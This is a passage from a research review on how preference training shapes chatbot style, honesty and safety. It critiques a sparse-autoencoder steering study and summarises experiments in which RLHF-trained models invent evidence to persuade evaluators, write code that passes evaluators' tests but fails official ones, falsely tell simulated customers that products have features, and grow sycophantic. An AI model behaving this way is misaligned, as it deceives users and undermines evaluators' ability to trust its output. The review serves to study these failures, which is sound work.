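The check also doesn't test whether the machine-written labels are accurate. DeepSeek and the researcher both relied on them, so if a label misdescribes its feature, the two can agree and both be wrong. Ferrao and colleagues had no quality scores for the labels because computing them would have taken too many resources.

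### What to divide by

Dividing by the number of features makes sense if typical features in the two groups are equally influential. The 2B model's style features clearly differ from the rest. They make up about 19% of the active features on the preference data but about half of the total activity on the benchmarks. If those proportions hold for the same text, active style features are on average roughly four times as strong as other active features. Steering them may well affect the loss more, whatever they represent.

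The order of ablation matters too. In the 9B model, switching off alignment steering raises the loss by 0.21 when style steering is still on, but by 0.89 when style steering is already off. The published ratio uses only the smaller number. Averaging the two would be fairer, as would doing the same for style (0.75 and 1.43).

The table compares several ways of measuring the effect of style relative to that of alignment. The last three rows are calculated from the published figures, and the final row assumes that the shares describe only the adapter's adjustments.

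| Measure | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per feature in the group | 37 | 5.5 |
| Loss per feature, corrected for wrongly included features | 21.7 | 3.1 |
| Loss per feature, averaged over both orders of ablation | 10 | 3.1 |
| Total loss, without dividing | 51 | 3.6 |
| Loss per adjustment that the adapter makes | 13 | 0.75 |

In the 2B model, style outweighs alignment by a wide margin in every comparison. The 9B result is less clear. The 9B model's adapter makes almost five times as many style adjustments as alignment adjustments, but removing the style adjustments raises the loss only 3.6 times as much as removing the alignment adjustments. The average alignment adjustment therefore lowers the loss slightly more than the average style adjustment.

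That is compatible with the adapter relying more on style in total, since making many adjustments of one kind is a form of reliance. But it counts against the idea that style features are especially powerful in the larger model, which is what the loss per feature seems to show.

The most useful missing test is an ablation of random features. The researchers could draw random groups of features that match the style group in how often and how strongly the adapter adjusts them, then switch them off in the same way. If most random groups raised the loss as much as the style group did, style would have no special role. Without this comparison, it is hard to say what ratio counts as large. The nearest substitute is the ratio of 4.2 from the paper's second version, if that version's labels did belong to a different autoencoder.

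### Steered models that can hardly write

The adapter lowers the loss effectively, but the models it steers produce much worse text. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the steered 2B model wins 0.98% of comparisons, against 8.48% for the untouched model. The steered 9B model wins 0.20%, against 34.71% for the untouched one, and the 9B model's score on school maths problems drops from 75.73 to zero with steering.

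In one published example, the steered 2B model is asked about actors who started on Broadway. It runs its words together, scatters bold markers and underscores through the answer, and slips into other scripts. The style group includes features for spacing and punctuation, and the adapter seems to have pushed them so far that the formatting broke. This broken formatting is nearly the opposite of the tidy headings and confident prose that readers usually mean when they complain that chatbots put style first.

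The SimPO loss allows this because it only compares two fixed answers. Suppose the average log probability per token is −1.0 for the chosen answer and −1.1 for the rejected one. With the settings used for the 2B model, the loss is 4.02. If training lowers these values to −3.0 and −3.75, the wider gap reduces the loss to 0.08, but the probability of a typical token in the chosen answer drops from 37% to 5%. A model can get much better at telling good answers from bad ones while becoming less likely to write either. It is unclear whether this happened here.

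A comment on *interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders*, an Alignment Forum post about the features behind reward scores, argues that preference training in general has to keep a model close to the one it started from, because large changes lead it into unintended optima. On this view, the adapter may have found one of those optima. Its use of style features would then be evidence of how a model fails when training changes it too much, and much weaker evidence of what a normally trained chatbot learns.

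Ferrao and colleagues reply that the adapter is a diagnostic tool, not a competitor to full fine-tuning, and that they ran the benchmarks mainly to confirm that it captures what the preference loss rewards. This is partly fair, since a tool for studying training needn't be a good chatbot. But it should behave like the training it is meant to diagnose, and in the 9B model it doesn't. With full SimPO training, that model scores 77.78 on the maths problems, slightly better than the untouched model, and has a preference loss of 2.74. The adapter reduces the loss further, to 2.46, but severely damages the model.

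That comparison is imperfect because the training data also differed. SimPO's developers trained the fully trained 9B model, which they released publicly, on answers written by Gemma, whereas the adapter for the 2B model was trained on answers written by Llama. Some of the damage could come from training on another model's answers. In the 2B model, where the researchers ran full training themselves, the maths score collapsed with either method, so the adapter is a more plausible stand-in for full training there.

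Steering features doesn't have to ruin a model. *DSPA*, by Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, also derives feature adjustments from preference data and applies them without changing any weights. It uses the features active in the prompt to choose which ones to adjust and, unlike Ferrao's adapter, changes only features that are already active at a given token. On models that include the same two sizes of Gemma 2, DSPA improves scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by an AI judge, and is competitive on AlpacaEval. The features it adjusts are therefore a better place to look for what a working model learns from preference data.

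### What the adapter without style features still does

Ferrao and colleagues also found that the 2B adapter's broken answers became readable again when they blocked it from adjusting style features. This supports their view that the style adjustments were causing the damage.

But the readable answers are still heavily styled. The untouched model's answer about state names opens by calling their origins a fascinating blend of influences. With the restricted adapter, the answer instead refers to "the genesis of American state appellations" and a tapestry of colonial history, and it keeps the headings, lists and bold type. Ferrao and colleagues take the more dramatic wording as a sign that SimPO successfully teaches a compelling tone.

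If style is defined more broadly to include tone, the restricted adapter still rewards it. The adapter can no longer use the features that DeepSeek classed as formatting, but it favours grander vocabulary instead. The four-point gain on TruthfulQA therefore doesn't show that a model becomes more truthful when style is removed. The answers are not obviously more accurate either. The one about Broadway describes Barbra Streisand as a seven-time Tony winner, though she has never won a competitive Tony.

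### Whose preferences the adapter learned

Any preference for style in the adapter's training pairs came from the reward model ArmoRM. Human raters might share it, but their preference for formatting varies considerably between datasets. However, ArmoRM combines scores for several qualities, including honesty, truthfulness and safety, and corrects for length. Training on its preferences should therefore encourage the adapter to use alignment features more than most preference signals would.

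UltraFeedback's prompts come from conversations with chatbots, machine-written instructions, older collections of language tasks, and two sets of questions about truthfulness. None of these sources is mainly about harmful requests, so features for harm probably seldom help to tell the two answers apart, and training would have done little to make the adapter use them.

One of the two sets of truthfulness questions is TruthfulQA, the benchmark Ferrao and colleagues used to measure truthfulness. Unless the version with ArmoRM's scores left those questions out, the models were trained on answers to some of the questions they were later tested on. This could explain some of the fully trained 2B model's gain on the benchmark. It doesn't so easily explain why the restricted adapter did better than the unrestricted one, since both were trained on the same data. But with that overlap, neither adapter's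 score would be good evidence of how truthful the models are on new questions.

A more convincing experiment would train the same adapter on human choices about harmful requests, such as those in PKU-SafeRLHF, and test it on questions outside the training data. If style features still dominated, the evidence for style-hacking would be much stronger.

### Whether the features mean what their labels say

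Everything so far is based on the assumption that a feature labelled "honesty" has something to do with honesty. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) gave a reason to doubt this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights were random numbers. Such a model has learned no concepts, yet automated tests rated its features about as interpretable as those of a trained model.

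A likely reason is that a random network still carries information about its input. A feature can respond reliably to commas, and get a sensible label, because commas are in the text. This is a bigger problem for honesty, which can't be identified from individual words, than for style, where many features are about commas and line breaks. An "honesty" feature might respond only to the word "honest". If so, the comparison between style and alignment is partly a comparison between features that match their labels and features that don't, and the first kind would be more useful to any adapter.

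Ferrao and colleagues cite this work and concede that researchers are still debating how far such features reflect what a model has learned. They rely on Gemma Scope's autoencoders being high-quality. Their ablations also offer some protection, because they show that the adjustments affect the loss whether or not the labels are right, though they don't show why the adjustments have this effect.

A feature's label is less informative about steering than about observation. The label summarises the text on which the feature is active, but doesn't describe what happens when an adapter adds the feature to a model processing something else. This makes the supposed universal formatting mask hard to assess. Its features have labels about legal proceedings and mathematical notation, but nothing in the steered answer about Broadway is legal or mathematical. The mask may well impose a rigid structure,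 as Ferrao and colleagues believe, but the labels alone don't support that claim.

*Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a prompt can alter which features are active while barely changing the model's output. Ferrao's data contains ordinary text rather than attacks, so this doesn't cast much doubt on the averages. It is a bigger concern for the proposal to use feature steering to audit models, because an audit has to work even when someone has a reason to fool it.

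### Studies that found more than style

*SAFER* (2025) examined the features of reward models trained on safety data. It ranked them by how differently they respond to chosen and rejected answers, and found interpretable features related to safety. The researchers then used those features to decide which training pairs to corrupt or remove. Changing a small amount of data made the reward model noticeably worse or better at safety, with little effect on ordinary chat. Preference training can evidently use safety features when they help distinguish chosen from rejected answers.

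This fits the explanation that Ferrao's adapter made little use of alignment features partly because its data rarely required them. It doesn't show that safety outweighs style, though, because *SAFER* looked specifically for safety features and didn't run the same comparison between safety and style features. It also studied reward models, which only score answers, while the adapter changes a model that writes them.

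A method called SARM could make the comparison more direct. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model that computes its score from sparse features, using one weight per feature:

reward = Σ (weight of feature × activity of feature)

Each feature's contribution is then measured in points of reward, so researchers could add up what style features and honesty features contribute to the score of one answer. They would not have to choose a group size to divide by, which is the choice that makes the 9B result so hard to interpret. They would still need trustworthy labels, and a weight on a feature for talking about honesty would not be a reward for being honest.

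Earlier work suggests that the labels of influential features need checking against real examples. *Interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders* found features with a large effect on a reward model's score and used them to write a poor answer that the model scored highly. One commenter found it strange that a reward model trained directly on human reviews was so bad, and wanted to see how the influential features behaved on training examples where they gave the wrong answer. The same test would be useful for style features. If they raise the score of the worse answer in many pairs, the reward model is relying on them too much, but if they mostly help it pick the better answer, some of the apparent bias is useful information.

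*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), which shares a co-author with Ferrao's paper, trained probes (small predictors) on sparse features of fine-tuned models to estimate the feedback the models had absorbed, then compared those estimates with the feedback they had actually received. This tests whether features track the training signal at all before anyone sorts them into groups. Ferrao's paper did not test its adapter this way. The evidence for heavy use of formatting features is still fairly strong for the 2B model but weak for the 9B model, and there is hardly any evidence about honesty in either.

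## What preference training does to honesty and safety

Several teams have compared a model's answers before and after preference training, and they often found that the model became less honest. The training in their experiments usually rewarded persuasive arguments or good news, and none of the teams showed that formatting caused the drop in honesty.

### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing people it did the task well. The study used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, the model had to pick one of two answers to a question and argue for it. APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 official tests each, and a program counts as correct only if it passes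 all of them.

The researchers used two small models with 7 billion parameters each, a Llama 2 model for reading and a DeepSeek model for coding. For reading, they trained one version with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and another with a reward model built from people's judgments of arguments for particular answers. They had too few human judgments for programming, so they rewarded the coding model when its programs passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot, their evaluators had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. The programming reward wasn't learned from human preferences, but it correlates with human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts correlate with another's (0.59 against 0.63).

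Evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had written them. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each reading question. Ten computing and electronics students had ten minutes for each program and could run tests on it. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
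|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of these set-ups. The right-hand column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows only how convincing the wrong answers were. When the reward was based on judgments of arguments, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

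The evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become careless. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models improved at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So reinforcement learning produces the effect only when wrong answers can earn the reward.

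The trained model doesn't seem to have persuaded evaluators mainly through style. In one example, about the finances of open-access journals, the original model defended a wrong answer with loose general reasoning. The trained model defended the same answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right. Both models tended to make up evidence, but the trained model's evidence was more convincing and its arguments more consistent. An authoritative tone may have helped, but the researchers didn't measure its effect separately.

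In programming, the model's wrong programs were presented less clearly after training, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. A reward for tidy presentation would have had the opposite effect. Evaluators couldn't follow the programs, so they had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program for the same problem was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the official tests and its errors were easier to spot.

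### The same experiment with the whole story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. During training, the software cut each QuALITY story to a few hundred tokens, roughly a tenth of its length, and the reward model was not given the story. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it rated 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the questions.

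Under those conditions, the model mostly couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have detected correct answers if it had, so the model could improve only its arguments. In the critics' reproduction, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then reran the Chatbot Arena version with whole stories for both models, a newer Llama 3.1 model, and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. With the newer model but the original shortened inputs, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. Even with the shortened inputs, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so part of the original result was evidently specific to the older set-up.

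The critics didn't repeat the human study, so they didn't test the most worrying finding. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing on the other 28%. They also didn't rerun the other reading set-up or the programming task, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This might have encouraged dense, unreadable code regardless of what evaluators liked. The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

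A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that popular training software often truncates inputs, and that a reward model without the story simulates a rater who has no time to check it. The point about raters is fair, since reading 5,000 tokens takes roughly 15 minutes and the evaluators had three. But it doesn't justify hiding the story from the model answering the question.

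The original experiment shows that RLHF can teach a model to persuade when the model can't find the right answer and the reward can't detect a wrong one. This finding is narrower than the paper's title. It resembles the worked example in which the reward model detects the list but not whether the facts are correct, except that persuasive argument replaces the list.

### Indifference to the truth

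A model that knows the answer and says something else is a clearer case of dishonesty. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure this. They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for statements made without regard to whether they are true. Their Bullshit Index compares what a model claims with what it appears to believe:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r(p, y)|

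Here p is the probability the model assigns to a statement being true when answering a multiple-choice question about it, and y is the model's claim to the user about that statement, coded 1 for true and 0 for false. If the model's claims follow its beliefs, the correlation r between p and y is close to 1 and the index is near 0. If the model makes the same claims regardless of its beliefs, the index is near 1. A model that consistently claims the opposite of its beliefs also gets an index near 0, but its r is negative.

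The researchers compared small Llama models before and after RLHF in a simulated shop. The assistant saw a table of features for three products, while the customer saw only the prices and asked for a particular feature. The researchers changed the table so that the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it. They recorded how often a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters told the customer that this product had the feature.

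| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed it after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, in about two-thirds of cases where its own table showed that a product lacked a feature, the model told customers that the product had it. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, not much more confused about them.

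They also claim that RLHF amplifies deception substantially more when the truth is unknown, but their figures show only a modest difference. False or unfounded claims rose by 63.6 points when the table had no entry and by 56.1 points when the product lacked the feature.

To see whether other misleading language increased, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini label each answer for four forms of bullshit. Empty rhetoric is flowery language with no substance. Weasel words are vague qualifiers such as "many experts say". Paltering is misleading someone with literally true statements, and unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each form changed the buyer's utility with the others held fixed. Utility is −1 for buying a product without the desired feature, 0 for buying nothing, and at most 1 for buying a product with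 it, depending on the price.

| Form | Increase after RLHF | Effect on utility before RLHF | Effect on utility after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Paltering | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

Of these, empty rhetoric is the closest to pure style. It became much more common, so the training rewarded it, or at least didn't discourage it, but it had no meaningful effect on what buyers ended up with. The harm came from selective truths and unsupported claims, which are matters of content.

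These labels are weaker evidence than the claims about product features because people disagreed widely about which answers deserved them. Their agreement score was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge matched the majority verdict in 70% to 90% of cases. The increases were also much smaller outside the shop setting, at about 8% to 10% on a broader set of advice scenarios and 4% to 10% on political questions.

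### Letting raters see what happened

The feedback behind these results came from a language model rather than people. The trained models came from an earlier paper by much the same team, Liang, Hu and colleagues' *RLHS* (2025), which used a larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, to play the customer. The simulated customer talked to two versions of the assistant, decided what to buy, and picked the conversation it preferred, all before it was told whether the product had the feature. The team collected 11,000 such comparisons for each kind of advice.

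A customer in this position can't distinguish a true "yes" from a false one, and would rather hear "yes". As training went on, satisfaction ratings rose steadily while the customer's actual utility fell, eventually below zero, where customers would have done better to buy nothing.

The researchers then made one change, letting the simulated customer see the outcome of the purchase before choosing the better conversation. With this change, both satisfaction and utility rose during training, and the assistant began to tell the customer when no product met the requirement. The result held for both DPO and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, and in a study with human participants.

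Although the researchers trained the models only on shopping conversations, the training also changed their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy fell after ordinary feedback and rose after feedback with hindsight.

This comparison is unusually well controlled because the starting models and training methods stayed the same. Preference training made the assistant less truthful when the rater couldn't check its claims and more truthful when the rater could. The bias came from the rater's lack of knowledge, so removing lists, headings or flowery language from the assistant's answers would not have fixed it.

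This set-up is extreme, however. The customer depended on the assistant for every fact except the price, and all the conversations were about choosing something to buy. A rater has at least some chance of spotting an error in the answers to many ordinary questions.

### Confidence that outruns knowledge

Preference training can make a model overconfident in two ways, which need separate tests. The probabilities the model assigns to its answers may stop matching how often those answers are correct, or the model may state its answers more firmly than those probabilities justify.

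The formula for KL-penalised training explains the change in probabilities without reference to style. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and the answers it rates at 70% are right about 70% of the time. If the reward model scores the first answer 0.5 higher and the penalty weight β is 0.1, training multiplies that answer's odds by exp(5), or about 148. The model would then give that answer 99.7% of the time, though it has learned nothing new about whether the answer is true.

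OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report (2023) found that the model's confidence matched its accuracy less closely after post-training, which included RLHF. On a subset of MMLU, the average gap between the two grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. Confidence here means the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, which a user who reads only the text wouldn't see.

In Liang and colleagues' shop, the model made firm claims to the customer more often after RLHF, and the increase was largest where its measured belief was low. When the table had no entry, the share of noncommittal answers fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. This result did not require rewarding a confident tone, because the customer preferred the claim itself.

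The penalties that Fein and colleagues found for hedged answers could push in the same direction by changing a chatbot's style, but the researchers didn't train one on those rewards to see whether it would stop hedging.

### Agreement that comes from the examples

Sycophancy is harder to attribute to preference training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* notes that some kinds of sycophancy grow stronger after RLHF, but that most of the evidence is observational. This evidence often doesn't show whether the cause is the reward, the optimisation algorithm or the combination of the two.

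Studies of finished chatbots can't settle this either. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in *Science* which found that chatbots were 49% more likely than people to affirm the existing view of someone asking for advice. Participants preferred the sycophantic models even when the models gave bad advice. That preference explains why sycophancy could earn reward, but the study didn't compare models before and after preference training.

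Measuring a model after each stage of training helps show which stage caused a change. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) did this in *More RLHF, More Trust?* with three Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and the original 7-billion-parameter Llama. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trained each model to imitate the chosen answers in about 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF without comparing them with the rejected answers. They then ran preference training on each fine-tuned model in two ways, once with a separate reward model and once with DPO.

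The models' rate of agreement with stereotypes about various groups rose from less than 40% at the start of training to more than 80% at the end. The supervised stage caused most of this increase and most of the drop in accuracy on TruthfulQA. That drop averaged 25% of the starting score, though Li and colleagues elsewhere call it slight. They suspect that the helpfulness data taught the models to agree with the user. If so, the models learned this mainly by copying the preferred answers in the supervised stage, before any training on the comparisons.

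*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) used supervised fine-tuning instead of preference training. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in a warmer tone, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models, from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies to make them warmer.

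The warm models were less accurate on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The size of the increase depended on what else was in the user's message.

| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 points |
| Question with deference to the model | 5.2 points |
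| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 points |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, well above most of these averages. Comparing the first and fourth rows shows that about two-thirds of the extra errors appear even when the user hasn't stated a belief to agree with. Sycophancy is therefore only part of the problem, and the warm models also seem to have become less accurate in general on these open-ended questions.

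Several controls support the view that warmth itself was responsible:

- Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct tone. Their results ranged from 3 points more errors than the original models to 13 points fewer.
- The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average loss only from 7.4 points to 7.0.
- Scores on MMLU and school maths held up, apart from an 8.6-point drop on MMLU for the smallest model, so the fine-tuning hadn't damaged the models across the board.
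- Simply instructing a model to be warm, with no training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

This is strong evidence that a change of tone can make a model less truthful, but two things complicate it. First, the researchers counted validating language as part of warmth. Validating people is partway to telling them they are right, so the rewrites may have taught some agreement along with the tone. Second, all five models had already been through their developers' post-training. Earlier preference training may have taught them to connect warmth with agreement, and the new examples may only have brought that out. The experiment shows that a developer can get this result without further preference optimisation, but it doesn't rule out a role for earlier rounds.

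Ibrahim and colleagues varied style directly but didn't use preference training. Wen, Liang and their colleagues used RLHF but didn't vary style, and Li and colleagues used data in which many traits differed at once. None of these experiments trained two otherwise identical models on preferences that differed only in whether they favoured lists, headings or bold type, then compared the models' honesty. The experiments therefore can't show that formatting is harmless, but they also provide no direct evidence that it caused the losses.

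### Training that improves truthfulness and safety

InstructGPT, the first of these systems to become well known, improved in important ways. In 2022, OpenAI published scores for each stage of its training, averaged over models of different sizes.

| Measure | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Made-up facts (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
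| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Supervised fine-tuning hardly changed the TruthfulQA score, but RLHF nearly doubled it. After RLHF, the model made up facts more often than the supervised model did, though still far less often than GPT-3. Whether RLHF appears to make a model less honest can therefore depend on the test used and on whether the comparison is with the raw model or the supervised one.

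Anthropic's early work on HH-RLHF, also from 2022, found that helpfulness conflicted with safety. Its models learned from comparisons for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and too much weight on harmlessness made them evasive, since declining to answer is an easy way to avoid harm.

Li and colleagues' later experiments on the same data gave mixed results for safety. The clearest improvement was in recognising immoral actions, where the share the models missed fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after training with a reward model and to 40.3% after DPO. This is weak evidence of better moral judgment, because every action in the test was wrong and the models had to say whether it was against human morality. A model that had simply become readier to say "yes" would also have improved, and it would also have agreed with more stereotypes, as the trained models did.

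Their toxicity results show more clearly how preference training can improve safety. Toxicity rose slightly when the models imitated the chosen answers and fell again during preference training, leaving little net change. Of the chosen answers, 5.7% were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. A model that imitates the chosen answers also learns their toxicity, whereas comparing them with the rejected ones teaches it which answers are less toxic.

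By contrast, leaks of private information increased by 12%, mainly during preference training. To test this, the researchers told each model some personal information, stressed that it was confidential, and then asked for it. Comparisons that reward helpfulness presumably favour doing what the user asks, and the data did little to train the models to make an exception for confidential information.

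Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models because earlier research found that size alone doesn't make a model more trustworthy, but that is weak evidence for the prediction. In the rerun of the QuALITY experiment, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and letting it reason first stopped accuracy from falling, even though the stories were still cut short. Apart from InstructGPT, GPT-4, Anthropic's early models and the larger models in the warmth study, the models trained in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and all of them date from 2024 or earlier. It is uncertain how large any effect is in the chatbots of 2026, whose training has more stages and more kinds of reward.

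The strongest safety gains come from data in which raters judge safety directly. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and trained a separate model to score each. Training then maximised the helpfulness score while keeping the harm score below a limit, so being useful or well presented couldn't compensate for exceeding that limit. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter model on their test prompts fell from 53% to about 2%. Raters in the same group's PKU-SafeRLHF data also marked down answers that fulfilled harmful requests, whereas LMArena's voters favoured them.

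## What happens when a style bias is removed

If rewarding style makes a model less honest or less safe, removing those rewards should reverse the effect, so correcting a style bias also tests whether it is the cause. Evidence from earlier attempts is mixed. Masking style features raised a small model's truthfulness score but lowered its maths score, while swapping the labels on some arena votes made a reward model safer without any change to formatting.

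In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues argue that such tests are easy to misread, because removing one bias from a reward can push the trained model towards another, and the usual checks don't detect this.

### How a correction can move a bias

More than one reward function can fit the same preference pairs. If thorough answers tend to be long, a developer who subtracts the reward for length may also remove some of the credit for thoroughness.

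Surface traits are also correlated with one another. Admitting doubt takes extra words, so a penalty on length also discourages it. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar link between length and sycophancy in 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster anyway were about 125 characters shorter than the others (95% confidence interval 109 to 140), after adjusting for the model and the post. A penalty on length could therefore favour telling people that they did nothing wrong.

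Finally, developers check a correction on one set of answers, the audit data, and then use the corrected reward to train a model that writes different answers. To show why this matters, the researchers define a reward model's linear reliance on a set of traits:

g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦR]

Φ is the list of an answer's traits, such as its length and confidence. R is the answer's score from the reward model, and E is an average over the audit data. The result is a list of coefficients, one per trait, from a single linear regression of the score on all the traits.

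The standard correction subtracts the part of the score that goes with length:

corrected reward = R − g_length × length

If the developer measures reliance again on the same answers, the number for length is exactly zero and the other numbers are unchanged. Any correction of this form would produce this apparently perfect result, because it follows from the algebra. The result therefore provides no information about a model trained on the corrected reward.

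The choice of audit data can reverse the correction. In one of the paper's constructed cases, the reward is a curved function of length. Reliance on length is 1.0 when the audit answers are of average length, but −1.4 when they are much shorter. A developer who used the shorter answers would add to the reward for length. This would happen to improve the trained model, while the correction based on average-length answers would make it worse.

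### Outcomes that a benchmark can't tell apart

Judging a correction properly requires training one model on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then comparing the two. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result by what happens to true quality and to the spurious traits the correction didn't target.

| True quality | No other spurious trait changes | Another spurious trait changes |
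|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection has two possible causes. The developer may have made the correction too strong, in which case a weaker one would help. Or the trait may have been a real sign of quality, in which case even a weak correction does some harm.

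Their main theorem is that no score computed on the audit data can reliably distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the benchmark has access to the true quality of every audit answer.

A simplified version of their proof needs only two style traits, length and confidence. Suppose a reward model adds up length, confidence and accuracy with equal weight, though people only want accuracy. All traits are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations, and the KL penalty weight β is 1. Removing length from the reward then lowers the trained model's average length by 1. The average of every other trait falls by that trait's correlation with length in the starting model's answers, or rises if the correlation is negative.

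| Starting model | Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

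Every row uses the same reward model, correction and audit data, so the benchmark scores are identical. Only the starting model differs, and it does not affect the scores because the benchmark is made of fixed answers.

The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common, so a good benchmark result could still be decent evidence, though not proof, that a correction works.

A second theorem is that developers can tell the outcomes apart if they also examine answers produced under the original and corrected rewards and track the other spurious traits. This is nearly true by definition, since the table classifies outcomes by those measurements, but it is still a useful standard. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two different starting models, either by training them briefly or by using the reward to pick the best of several answers. Developers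 would then report accuracy along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. A correction that passes could still have moved the bias to a trait that nobody measured.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

The researchers also produced a substitution in real training. They took Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, and trained it on UltraFeedback prompts with scores from a second-generation Skywork reward model. The training method was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted a length penalty from each score:

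reward = reward model score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds for 600 steps. At λ = 8, an answer lost eight points for every 100 tokens. The table compares λ = 0 with λ = 8.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
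| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The third row gives the probability that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so confidence assigned at random would score 0.5. The penalty made the model more confident overall and made its confidence a worse guide to whether it was right. Accuracy fell by 15 points on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU didn't change, so a developer who tested only with MMLU would have missed the drop. The model's tendency to give in to users didn't reliably change.

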